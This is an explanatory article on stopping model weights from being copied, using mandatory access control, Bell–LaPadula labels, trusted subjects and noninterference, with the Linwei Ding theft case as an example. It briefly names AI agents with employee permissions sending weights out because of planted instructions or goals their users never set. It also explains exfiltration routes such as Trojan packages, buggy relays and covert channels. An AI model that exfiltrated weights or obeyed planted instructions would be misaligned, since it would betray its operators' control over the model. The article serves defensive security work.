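# Mandatory access control and information-flow labels against copying model weights

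## Model weights as files, and the two kinds of access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy determines which programs may read or write which data, and neither users nor their programs can change the policy. Most versions rely on labels, which are marks on programs and files that the operating system compares before it lets a program access a file. The method developed in American military computing, where people with different clearances shared machines that held classified documents. AI developers have a similar problem with model weights. Many employees and programs need to use the weights, but an unauthorized person needs only one copy to run the model.

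Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored on disk like any other data. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in the estimate RAND used. A thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers combine, though RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on news reports about Meta and Mistral.

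### How large a checkpoint is

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training, often with other training state. The size of the weights is roughly the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes each one takes up. At 16 bits, a common precision for finished models, each parameter takes up two bytes.

Amazon released its Ergo model at three precisions, which makes it convenient for comparing file sizes. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Jeff Bezos announced it on 1 December 2026, according to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the file sizes as 2.22 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. The smallest file is somewhat more than a quarter the size of the largest because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors. Moonshot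 AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes 4-bit weights for a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The software developer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 TB.

Anyone may download Ergo or Kimi K3, so their weights are not secret. Their file sizes are a useful reference because the sizes of closed models are harder to find. For GPT-4, RAND had only an outside estimate, "in the terabytes".

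The example from here on is "model A", a closed model with a 1 TB checkpoint. That is 10^12 bytes, or about 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, less than half the size of Ergo. RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a very large file is easier to monitor. That is true, but a 4-bit version of model A would take up only about 250 GB, and a thief might well accept the loss in quality.

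Checkpoints for resuming training are several times larger than the weights alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 GB, or twelve bytes per parameter. This covers a 32-bit master copy of each weight and the two running averages that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps for it. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an account of further training on a Qwen model, reports 923 GB saved for resuming training and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights saved for serving and evaluation. At those two ratios, a full training checkpoint of model A would be 4 to 6 TB. Someone who only wants to run the model can discard most of that data.

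### Where the copies are

During training, the weights are held in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to each graphics processor (GPU), and a large model is spread across many GPUs. The job writes a checkpoint at intervals so that a hardware fault doesn't erase weeks of work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training run on 504 GPUs, found that the run saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours 13 minutes during stable training, or roughly eleven a day. The checkpoints went to a shared file system, which many machines can use over the network as if it were a local disk. It could hold about 2,252 TB, enough for some two thousand files the size of model A's.

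On the way to disk, the data usually passes through host memory, the main memory of the server that houses the GPUs. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) set aside 80 GB of it on each four-GPU server, enough to hold that server's share of roughly one checkpoint while the system copied it to shared storage. *FlashNext-RL* instead saved full checkpoints to a drive inside the training server, which took only about 70 seconds but meant losing the checkpoint if the server had to be replaced. Its original method for exporting the 16-bit weights also gathered the whole model into the host memory of a single process. A later method passes the weights through a small pool of buffers instead. The change was made to improve speed and memory use, but it also matters for security, because under the old method an attacker could have copied the whole model from one ordinary process.

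Reinforcement learning moves weights more often, because one group of GPUs updates the model while another generates text with it and repeatedly needs the new weights. Older systems passed them through storage. For a 32-billion-parameter model, *Laminar* (2025) measured about 8 seconds to convert one 4 GB piece for sending, then another 10 to 20 seconds to send it over the network. Its own design keeps relay copies in host memory. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) bypasses both storage and host memory, sending a full set of weights from GPU to GPU for every replica (a separate running copy of the model). *fabric-lib* (2025) reports such a transfer in 1.3 seconds, from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating ones, for models of up to a trillion parameters. At the 8-bit precision used on the receiving side, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, roughly the size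 of model A's checkpoint. A routine transfer inside the cluster can therefore move a terabyte between machines in little more than a second without any program opening a file.

Serving a model creates more copies of its weights. According to *FlashBoot* (2026), a service loads weights when it first starts, wakes from idleness, adds replicas to meet rising demand or recovers from a machine failure. Each replica may need many GPUs. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives a minimum of sixteen for the 16-bit version and four for the 4-bit one. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) notes that under earlier fast-loading systems, every server still receives and holds its own copy.

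Some copies also remain in memory after the program that loaded them exits. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 16 GB model took about 11 seconds to initialise whether its file was on a network file system or on local storage, because the operating system had kept the contents in host memory after the first read and each new process got them from there. That memory belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program still needs permission on the file to read the copy in memory, but someone who controls the kernel does not.

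All of these commonly rely on an object store, a network service that keeps files in named containers ("buckets") and gives them to anyone who presents valid credentials. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights has an entry for additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, which are a clear risk when there are this many copies.

### The terms of access control

Suppose a researcher at the company runs a job to study how model A responds internally to test questions. The job has to read the checkpoint, although RAND believes most uses of weights don't require free read access to all of them and could go through narrower interfaces. The job can also reach a shared scratch directory, where everyone on the cluster leaves temporary files; a metrics dashboard, a web page to which jobs send figures such as speed and error rates; and, over the internet, a storage bucket in an outside cloud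 account that the company doesn't control.

In access control, a subject is a process acting for a user, and an object is something that a subject reads or writes. The running job is a subject. The checkpoint, the scratch directory and the network connection to the dashboard are objects. The researcher is, strictly speaking, neither, because computers check what programs do, and a program can do things that its user never intended.

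Under discretionary access control (DAC), the owner of an object, or a program acting for the owner, can change the object's access rules. Ordinary Unix file permissions are a familiar example. Suppose the training team's account owns the checkpoint and has given read permission to a group that includes the researcher. Any person or program using that account could open the file to the whole cluster with one command. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the "Orange Book" of the 1980s, calls the control discretionary because a subject with a permission can pass it, perhaps indirectly, to another subject.

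Under mandatory access control (MAC), administrators set rules that a file's owner can't override. For example, they might allow only approved evaluation jobs to open files marked as weights. If the owner then makes the checkpoint readable to everyone, a web browser running under the owner's account still can't open it. On most systems that have both kinds of access control, a request has to satisfy both.

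The mark in that example is a security label. In the military tradition, a label has a level, such as Secret, and a set of categories that narrow it to particular subjects. Model A's checkpoint might have the level "Restricted" and the category "model-A", while the scratch directory might have the lower level "Internal" and no category. The researcher's job also has a label, and the system compares the labels before allowing a read or write.

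A reference monitor is the mechanism that checks every request by a subject to access an object against the policy. It has to be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering, and small enough for people to verify that it is correct. When the researcher's job tries to open the checkpoint, for instance, code in the kernel runs the check before the job receives any data. A script that searches the scratch directory every night for suspiciously large files is not a reference monitor, because the copy may have been there for hours before the script runs.

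The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. On the researcher's machine, it includes the processor, the kernel and, if it runs with administrator rights, the job scheduler. The researcher's graphing library is outside the TCB because a fault in it shouldn't let anyone bypass the policy. If the machine uses shared storage, the TCB also includes the file server, which supplies the data.

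### Who may read, and where the data may go

File permissions control who may read a file. The researcher's job is correctly allowed to read model A's checkpoint, because it can't do its work otherwise. Once it has done so, the weights are in its own memory. The permissions on the original file don't control whether the job can then write the weights to the scratch directory, the dashboard or the outside bucket. In practice, then, a job that is allowed to read the weights can also copy them.

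MAC differs from DAC in who can change the rules, and a mandatory rule may still control only reading. For example, no user can change a mandatory rule that only evaluation jobs may open weight files, but the rule doesn't restrict what an evaluation job then writes to the scratch directory. To control where the data goes, a system has to use a record of what the job has read, or was allowed to read, when deciding what the job may write. This is called information-flow control, and systems usually keep the record in labels.

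### Four adversaries

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Rules about reading and writing are relevant to only some of them. The most important here are those in which the adversary already has permission to read the weights.

A dishonest insider can read model A through a job he is authorized to run, and can choose where that job writes. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but disagreed considerably about more exotic attacks.

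An outsider with stolen credentials can log in as the researcher and do whatever the researcher's account allows. RAND's list includes several ways to gain this access, such as tricking employees and finding credentials left exposed.

A compromised program run by an honest user can read and write everything that the user's job can, without the user knowing. The job that studies model A probably relies on dozens of software packages written by strangers, and tampering with one of them might be enough to compromise the job. RAND treats code that an organisation builds into its own software as a separate line of attack.

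An AI agent working with an employee's permissions can read files, run commands and open network connections as that employee, and can do so for hours without anyone watching each step. It may send data to the wrong place by mistake, because a document it has read contains planted instructions, or because it is pursuing a goal its user never set. RAND's 2024 list has no entry for such an agent. The nearest item is a prompt that causes a system to execute code. By the time of Ergo's release, Amazon was warning in its announcement, which eTeknix reprinted, that an agent able to run commands can also delete files or expose credentials.

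## Why permission to read weights is also permission to copy them

A process that may read one file and write another can copy the contents of the first into the second. The operating system allows both the read and the write because the process has permission for each. Anyone who may read the second file can then read the copied contents, even without permission to open the first. Nita-Rotaru's university lecture slides, *Access Control Models*, give the general rule that under unrestricted discretionary control, information can flow from any object a subject can read to any object it can write.

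Permissions belong to files, and the bytes in a program's memory carry no record of which file they came from. A program that can read the weights can therefore copy them without any programming error.

### The checkpoint, the scratch directory and the bucket

An access control list records which users may read or write an object. The list for model A's checkpoint allows the training team's account to read and write, but allows the evaluation group, which includes the researcher, only to read. The outside bucket has its own list, and the bucket's owner has set it to allow the researcher's job to upload files.

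The kernel lets the job open the checkpoint because the researcher is in the evaluation group. The job then writes the weights to a new file in the scratch directory. The researcher owns this file, and on many Linux systems every user can read a new file unless the program that creates it sets stricter permissions. Finally, the job uploads the weights to the bucket, and the cloud provider checks the request against the bucket owner's list.

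| Object | Who may read it before the job runs | Who may read it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Training account, evaluation group | Training account, evaluation group |
| Copy in the scratch directory | (no copy yet) | Everyone on the cluster |
| Copy in the outside bucket | (no copy yet) | Anyone the bucket's owner chooses |

Copying doesn't change the checkpoint's access list. An administrator who inspected the list would find nothing wrong, and a log of reads would show an approved job opening a file it was supposed to open. If the training team later removed the researcher from the evaluation group, both copies would remain. The copying can also happen in stages. The job might write to a directory that only one colleague can read, and that colleague's nightly backup might then copy the file somewhere more public.

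### The Linwei Ding case

A theft of documents from Google shows how this can happen. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it, and the AI models and applications it supported. Google restricted the trade secrets in the case to employees whose duties related to them.

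Ding took trade-secret documents, not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists design specifications for chips, hardware and software, and the 2025 version adds material on a custom network card.

Prosecutors said that Ding copied data from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

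Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network. The Department of Justice's 2024 press release *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleged that Ding's method evaded this system. One plausible reason is that each PDF was a new file with no technical connection to the document it came from.

Google did notice a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, and by 8 December a company investigator was questioning him. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google found those around 29 December, when its staff searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. This was about nineteen months after the first upload,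 although Google's own records contained the evidence.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the theft convictions stood. In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

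Weights would have been harder to remove this way. Even at a generous megabyte per page, 14,000 pages come to 14 GB, or 1.4 percent of model A's checkpoint, and a terabyte is too large to paste into a note. The case is therefore good evidence that an authorized reader can take copies, but much weaker evidence about how long a company would take to notice a stolen checkpoint. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the case, stresses that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools, as the researcher's job would.

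### When the user is honest

The same copying can happen when an honest user runs a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that the user would not have chosen. In Nita-Rotaru's example, user A may read file F and write to file G, while user B may read G but not F. A runs a program called Goodies, and hidden code in it reads F and writes the contents to G. The system allows both requests because they come from a process running as A. B can then read the contents of F by opening G.

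The attacker usually prepares the file that will receive the copy. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 account of military computer security, describes a word processor whose author has added a function that copies other people's private files into his own directory. When a victim runs the program, it has the victim's permissions and can read the victim's private files. The attacker owns the destination, so he can set its permissions to let the program write there.

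On the cluster, the Trojan horse might be a package that the researcher installs to plot results. Once the job has loaded model A, the package can read the weights from the job's memory without opening the checkpoint. It can then send them to an attacker's bucket.

A program written in good faith can do the same thing if it has a bug that lets a malicious input file take control of it. It then carries out the attacker's instructions with the user's permissions. Nita-Rotaru argues that the underlying fault is in how systems assign responsibility for a request, not in letting owners set the rules. The system attributes everything a process does to the user who started it, even when the program's author or the supplier of its input is responsible. A newer example is an AI agent that follows instructions planted in a web page, because the page's author is directing a process that runs with the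 researcher's permissions.

Nita-Rotaru proposes counting those other people when deciding what a process may do. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a job from reading model A if the job had loaded a package from anyone without permission to read that model. This would block the Trojan horse, but also most ordinary research jobs, because they depend on outside packages.

### Tightening the access lists

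The company could usefully shorten the list of who can read the checkpoint, because each reader it removes is one fewer person, and one fewer set of programs, that can copy the weights. But some readers must remain for anyone to use the model, and each of them can still copy the weights.

Administrators could also tighten the access lists on the places where a copy might go. This works only if nobody who can read the checkpoint can write to anything that a non-reader can read. That rule covers the scratch directory, the dashboard, email, every network connection and files that don't exist yet. Discretionary control can't maintain it, because a job owns the files it creates and can change their permissions. Someone outside the company controls the outside bucket's list, although the company can sometimes block uploads to outside accounts by other means.

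A system could impose the rule centrally on every program. Military systems do roughly this with their ban on "writing down", which stops a process that can read highly classified data from writing to anything with a lower classification.

### What Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

Access lists change as people share files, so an administrator may also want to know who could eventually gain permission to read the checkpoint. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights subject s has to object o, such as read, write or own.

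Programs change the matrix through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of primitive operations. These can enter a right into a cell, delete one, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

> If *own* is in P[owner, file], enter *read* into P[friend, file].

A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands could leak it. Since owners often share files on purpose, Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. For model A, an administrator might remove the training team's account and check whether the remaining subjects could still leak the right to read the checkpoint.

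Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every protection system and starting matrix. Their proof uses a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the one that represents the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a Turing machine will do so.

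Some restricted cases are decidable:

- **One operation per command.** An algorithm exists if every command performs a single primitive operation. This excludes even ordinary file creation, which has to create the file and also make someone its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the original proof of how hard this case is, and corrected it.
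- **No creation of subjects or objects.** The question is decidable but "PSPACE-complete", which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the matrix in the worst case.
- **Particular systems.** *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

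Harrison and colleagues ruled out a general method for proving that systems are safe, but they pointed out that an administrator may still be able to prove it for a specific system.

Harrison and colleagues' result is about the spread of rights, not the copying of contents. When the researcher's job writes the weights to the scratch directory, nobody gains permission to read the checkpoint. People gain permission to read a different object, and the matrix doesn't record that the two contain the same data. Harrison and colleagues noted that their model doesn't directly represent the transfer of data when a program reads a file. A system could therefore be provably safe in their sense while everyone on the cluster was reading a copy of model A.

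If the lists stay fixed, an administrator can easily work out where the weights could go. The administrator draws an arrow from each object to every process that may read it, and from each process to every object it may write, then follows the arrows from the checkpoint. A computer can do this quickly even for a large cluster. With a shared scratch directory, however, the arrows soon lead to every user.

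### Originator control and digital rights management

Some classified documents carry a marking that lets a recipient read them but not pass them on without the consent of the originator, the organisation that created them. To enforce this on a computer, the originator's restrictions would have to apply to every copy, and the person who made a copy could not loosen them. Ordinary file permissions don't enforce this, because the researcher owns the copy in the scratch directory and can choose who reads it.

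To enforce originator control, the system has to identify which files are copies. A trusted copying program can transfer the restrictions along with the data. But the researcher's job reads the weights into memory and may write them out compressed or at lower precision, under any name, with no guarantee that the restrictions carry over. Unless the company can trust every program that reads the weights to mark its output correctly, the system has to treat anything the job writes as possibly containing weights.

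Digital rights management, which publishers use for films and e-books, keeps a file encrypted and releases the key only to an approved program. Copying the encrypted file does little harm, but the approved program has to decrypt the data to use it. A film player is supposed to show the film without letting the viewer save a decrypted copy. If viewers could use the key in a player of their own, the encryption would not stop them from saving one.

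An encrypted copy of model A could likewise be stored safely in the scratch directory if the key were kept elsewhere. But GPUs ordinarily calculate with decrypted weights, so some program has to load them. If that program is the researcher's own job, it can copy the weights just as before. The company could instead run a trusted program that loads the model, accepts test questions and returns the model's internal responses. This program would be part of the trusted computing base, along with the kernel and hardware that keep other programs out of its memory. It would also need a narrow interface, because a researcher who could request any weight by position could copy the whole model one request at a time.

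An AI company is in a better position to prevent copying than a film studio, because it owns the machines that run the trusted program. But its researchers may write new code every day, while a viewer only needs to play the film. Whenever a researcher's code needs the weights themselves, the company has to review it or accept another program that can copy them.

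## The Bell–LaPadula rules applied to a weight file

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that access lists can change in ways that no general method can predict. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, cited their result and looked for restrictions that would make a system's security easy to decide. She proposed giving every file and process a class, and fixing in advance which classes information may flow between. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, had already begun to set out rules of this kind at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and the designers of many prototype military systems adopted them.

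### Labels and dominance

Suppose the company has three levels, Public, Internal and Weights, from lowest to highest. It also has a category for each of its two models, A and B. A label lists the level first and then the set of categories, so model A's checkpoint has the label (Weights, {A}). The scratch directory and the dashboard have the label (Internal, ∅), where ∅ means no categories. The outside bucket has the label (Public, ∅) because the company doesn't control who reads it.

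One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. In symbols, with ≥ for "dominates" when it stands between labels:

> (L₁, C₁) ≥ (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

(Weights, {A}) dominates (Internal, ∅), but (Weights, {A}) and (Weights, {B}) are not comparable because each has a category the other lacks. Bellovin (2005) gives a military example in a university lecture: neither a Secret clearance for submarines nor a Top Secret clearance for planes is higher than the other.

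Labels like these form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single lowest label that dominates both. That label has the higher of the two levels and all the categories of either label. A file that mixes weights from both models therefore belongs at (Weights, {A, B}), and only people cleared for both models may read it. Any two labels also have a single highest label that both dominate, which has the lower of the two levels and only the categories they share.

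Denning argued that a lattice follows from how information moves. If a program may copy data from class X to class Y, and from Y to class Z, a ban on copying directly from X to Z achieves nothing, because the two permitted copies have the same effect. Permission to flow must therefore be transitive. Similarly, a program that may write the sum of two numbers to a file must also be allowed to write either number alone, since the other might be zero.

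### The three rules

*The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restated the rules in more conventional notation. The model has two basic kinds of access. Observing an object takes information out of it, and altering an object puts information in. Read access allows only observing, "append" access allows only altering, and write access allows both.

Each user has a fixed clearance. A process running for that user has a current label, which the clearance must dominate. For example, the researcher has clearance for (Weights, {A}) but can run a job at (Internal, ∅) when the work doesn't involve weights.

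In the formulas below, s is a subject, o is an object and ⇒ means "implies". The simple security property is:

> (s, o) ∈ observe ⇒ clearance(s) ≥ label(o)

A subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. This rule adapts the military's rule for paper documents to computers.

The *-property (pronounced "star property") has two parts:

> (s, o) ∈ observe ⇒ current(s) ≥ label(o)

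> (s, o) ∈ alter ⇒ label(o) ≥ current(s)

A process may read only objects at or below its current label. It may write only to objects at or above that label, which is the ban on writing down.

The discretionary property uses an access matrix M, like the one that Harrison and colleagues studied, and a list b of all the accesses now in progress:

> (s, o, x) ∈ b ⇒ x ∈ M[s, o]

A subject may have a given kind of access to an object only if the access matrix permits it. Ordinary file permissions are one way to record the matrix.

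The simple security property alone does not prevent copying. Bell and LaPadula pointed out that their model protects containers of information, not the information itself, so a malicious program could move classified data into a container with a lower label. Denning found what appeared to be this fault in ADEPT-50, a 1960s time-sharing system. According to a published description, a process with Top Secret clearance could write to an existing unclassified file.

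The *-property closes this gap because dominance is transitive. If a process s can read object x and write to object y, then label(y) ≥ current(s) ≥ label(x). Data can therefore move only to an object whose label dominates the source's label.

This holds whatever the program does with the data. The program could compress the weights, encrypt them or convert them to 4 bits. It could also read one bit of a weight and then either change a file or leave it alone, so that anyone who can read the file learns the bit. Denning called this an implicit flow, because information moves even though no instruction copies the weight. The *-property blocks it too, because the process can't write to the file.

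### What the researcher's job may do

The table applies the two label rules to one job in which the researcher studies model A and another in which the researcher does ordinary work. "Write" here means any access that alters the object.

| Object | Label | Job at (Weights, {A}) | Job at (Internal, ∅) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of model A | (Weights, {A}) | Read and write | Write only |
| Checkpoint of model B | (Weights, {B}) | Neither | Write only |
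| Scratch directory | (Internal, ∅) | Read only | Read and write |
| Metrics dashboard | (Internal, ∅) | Read only | Read and write |
| Outside bucket | (Public, ∅) | Read only | Read only |

The job at (Weights, {A}) can open model A's checkpoint, as the researcher's work requires. When it tries to copy the weights into the scratch directory, the kernel checks whether (Internal, ∅) dominates (Weights, {A}). It doesn't, so the kernel denies the write. An upload to the bucket fails for the same reason, even though the bucket's owner allows it.

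The kernel would apply the rule in the same way to a dishonest researcher, an outsider using the researcher's password, a tampered package or an AI agent, because they all act through a process with the same label and none can change the rule. The researcher can still save working files if the company sets up a second scratch directory at (Weights, {A}). Copies there remain under the same restrictions as the checkpoint.

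The job's memory also has to count as an object. Otherwise the job could close the checkpoint, lower its current label to (Internal, ∅) and write out the weights it still held in memory.

These rules are hard to apply to network connections, which usually carry data both ways. The table allows the job to read from the bucket, but to download a file the job has to send a request, and a request can carry stolen data. The company would have to block the connection or have another program fetch the file.

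The discretionary property removes some of the permissions in the table. For example, the label (Weights, {A}) would allow the job to overwrite model A's checkpoint, but the checkpoint's access list gives the researcher's group only read permission.

Bell and LaPadula's label rules protect only secrecy, so without that access list, even an Internal job could alter a checkpoint that it had no right to read. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, devised a matching set of rules for integrity, meaning protection against improper changes. Under his strict policy, each subject and object has a separate integrity label, and a process may write only to objects at or below its own level and read only objects at or above it. If model A's checkpoint has high integrity and a package from the internet has low integrity, a process running the package can't tamper with the weights. A high-integrity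 training job can't read the package's output either, because bad data could corrupt the weights indirectly. This policy is hard to apply to model training because much training data also comes from the internet, and the company would need a trusted program to check it and raise its integrity label.

### The loss value and trusted subjects

While running, the researcher's job computes a loss value, which measures the model's error. The researcher wants to send it to the dashboard, where colleagues follow many jobs at once. The value might take up four bytes and reveal almost nothing about the weights, but the kernel compares labels without examining the data. The job has the label (Weights, {A}) and the dashboard has the label (Internal, ∅), so the kernel refuses this write just as it refused the copy.

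The company could raise the dashboard's label to (Weights, {A}), but then only people with clearance for model A could view it. A dashboard that also showed results from model B would need the label (Weights, {A, B}), and even fewer people could view it. Labels tend to rise this way as people combine data.

Bell and LaPadula's solution was the trusted subject, a process exempt from the *-property. Bell writes in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that the idea came from difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure Unix system, where the original *-property had proved too simple. A trusted subject must still obey the simple security and discretionary properties, so it can't read above its clearance or ignore an access list.

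On the cluster, the trusted subject could be a small relay program. The job writes its loss value to a file labelled (Weights, {A}), and the relay reads the file and posts the number to the dashboard. The relay should check that the file contains a single number in a plausible range, round it to a few digits and limit how often it posts. Without these restrictions, a malicious job could write pieces of the weights in place of the loss value. A relay that passed one four-byte number per second could carry at most about 350 kilobytes a day, so a terabyte would take nearly 8,000 years.

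That estimate assumes the relay works correctly. If a bug made it accept files of any size, the job could send out the whole checkpoint, and the kernel would allow every write. Before the company installed the relay, an ordinary program running at (Weights, {A}) couldn't send weights to the dashboard, even if it had a bug, as long as the trusted computing base worked. Now the relay is part of that base, and someone has to review its code, the libraries it uses and every later update. The same applies to any other program the company exempts, such as one that exports a finished model or backs up checkpoints to an outside service.

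In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt a program from the policy without limiting what it can do. They wanted designers to state exactly how such a program may interact with the rest of the system, and then to prove that it does no more. The relay's exemption would cover only posting a rounded loss value to the dashboard.

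### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

In the Bell–LaPadula model, a system state is secure if every access in progress satisfies the three properties, allowing for the exemption of trusted subjects. A system is secure if every state it can reach is secure.

Their Basic Security Theorem gives the conditions for this. The system must start in a secure state, and no step may grant a new access that breaks a rule or keep an old access that has come to break one. The proof is by induction: the starting state is secure and every step preserves security, so all later states are secure. Bell and LaPadula applied results of this kind to eleven operations modelled on Multics, an early time-sharing system. For instance, the operation that grants read access first compares the object's label with the user's clearance and, unless the subject is trusted, with the subject's current label.

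McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem was not evidence that the model had captured the meaning of security, although some people had taken it as such. McLean reversed the rule on writing, so that a process could write only to objects at or below its current label. A program could then copy secrets into an unclassified file, yet he proved the same theorem for the reversed rules. The theorem depends on induction over a series of states and would hold for almost any definition of a secure state. McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had claimed only that checking each step was sufficient.

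McLean next objected to the definition itself. His *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) describes an imaginary system called System Z. According to Open Measure's dictionary entry *System Z*, when any subject requests access to anything, the system lowers every subject and every object to the lowest label. If the company's cluster worked this way, a request to read a file in the scratch directory would change the checkpoint's label to (Public, ∅). The job could then upload the weights to the outside bucket without writing down, because the job and the bucket would have the same label. Every state would satisfy the label rules, so the system would count as secure under the definition. McLean concluded that no definition that rests only on secure states can be adequate.

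Bell replied that he and LaPadula had built a model in the scientific sense, a simplified description for analysing particular questions. They had chosen three aspects of security and said there were others. A designer who doesn't want an operation that lowers every label can leave it out or add a rule against it. Bell also argued that such an operation can be legitimate. His example was a portable computer for soldiers in forward positions, which overwrites all its files when capture is imminent and then marks the empty files unclassified.

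Bell was right that an operation like System Z's can be useful, but his example is safe only because the machine erases the data first, which the three properties don't require. The year before McLean's paper on System Z, Rushby pointed out a similar gap in the definition while examining Bell and LaPadula's own operation for changing an object's label. The operation forbids untrusted subjects to lower the label. Rushby called this condition "utterly essential" to any real security, but the formal definition of security doesn't require it. Bell and LaPadula's working rules were therefore stricter than their definition and would have stopped an untrusted subject from doing what System Z does.

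### When labels may change

The missing condition is called tranquility. Bell distinguished two versions:

- **Strong tranquility:** the labels on objects never change after the system starts.
- **Weak tranquility:** the labels on objects change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks for it.

Strong tranquility would rule out System Z and would suit a checkpoint that always stays secret. But if the company later decided to publish model A, a trusted program would have to copy the weights into a new file labelled (Public, ∅), because nobody could change the label on the existing file. Weak tranquility would allow an authorized person to change the label directly. That authority is at least as sensitive as permission to read the weights, because whoever has it can remove the restriction on copying them. An auditor should therefore check who can change labels as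 well as who can read the checkpoint.

Raising a label can also leak data. Rushby describes a case in which a trusted program is copying between two files with the same label. Another process raises the source file's label and writes more sensitive data to it. The trusted program then copies the new data into the file that still has the lower label. Its author may have checked the code carefully without considering that a label could change while the program was running. The system can prevent this by refusing to change the label of any object that a process is using.

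Even with that precaution, a malicious program can send a message by choosing which files to raise to a higher label, since an accomplice can see which labels have changed. Rushby (1992) explained in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that the model doesn't cover this leak because it controls the flow of information only through the objects it includes, and the system's own table of labels isn't one of them.

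### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer defined security by what users can observe rather than by reads, writes or labels on files. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A multilevel system is secure in this sense if users at higher levels never interfere with users at lower ones.

Rushby put the definition as an equation. Let α be any sequence of actions by everyone on the system, and let a be a later action by a particular user, such as loading the dashboard. Let purge(α) be the same sequence without the actions of anyone from whom information may not flow to that user. The system is secure if, for every α and every a:

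> output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α)), a)

Suppose an employee works at (Internal, ∅) while the researcher's job runs at (Weights, {A}). Under noninterference, the employee must see the same files, error messages and dashboard pages as if the job had never run. But if the job fills a shared disk with files at its own label, the employee's next attempt to save a file may fail. The job has obeyed all three Bell–LaPadula properties, yet it has interfered with the employee and could use the disk as a covert channel to send signals. Noninterference rules out this channel in principle, provided that the mathematical description of the system includes everything the employee can observe. A description that left out timing would miss signals sent by varying how long a request takes.

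Rushby proved that the simple security and *-properties do guarantee noninterference under certain conditions. Labels must stay fixed, and the system must meet three assumptions about its reference monitor:

- What a process sees depends only on objects that it may read.
- When a process changes an object, the new value depends only on objects that the process may read.
- A process changes only objects that it may write to.

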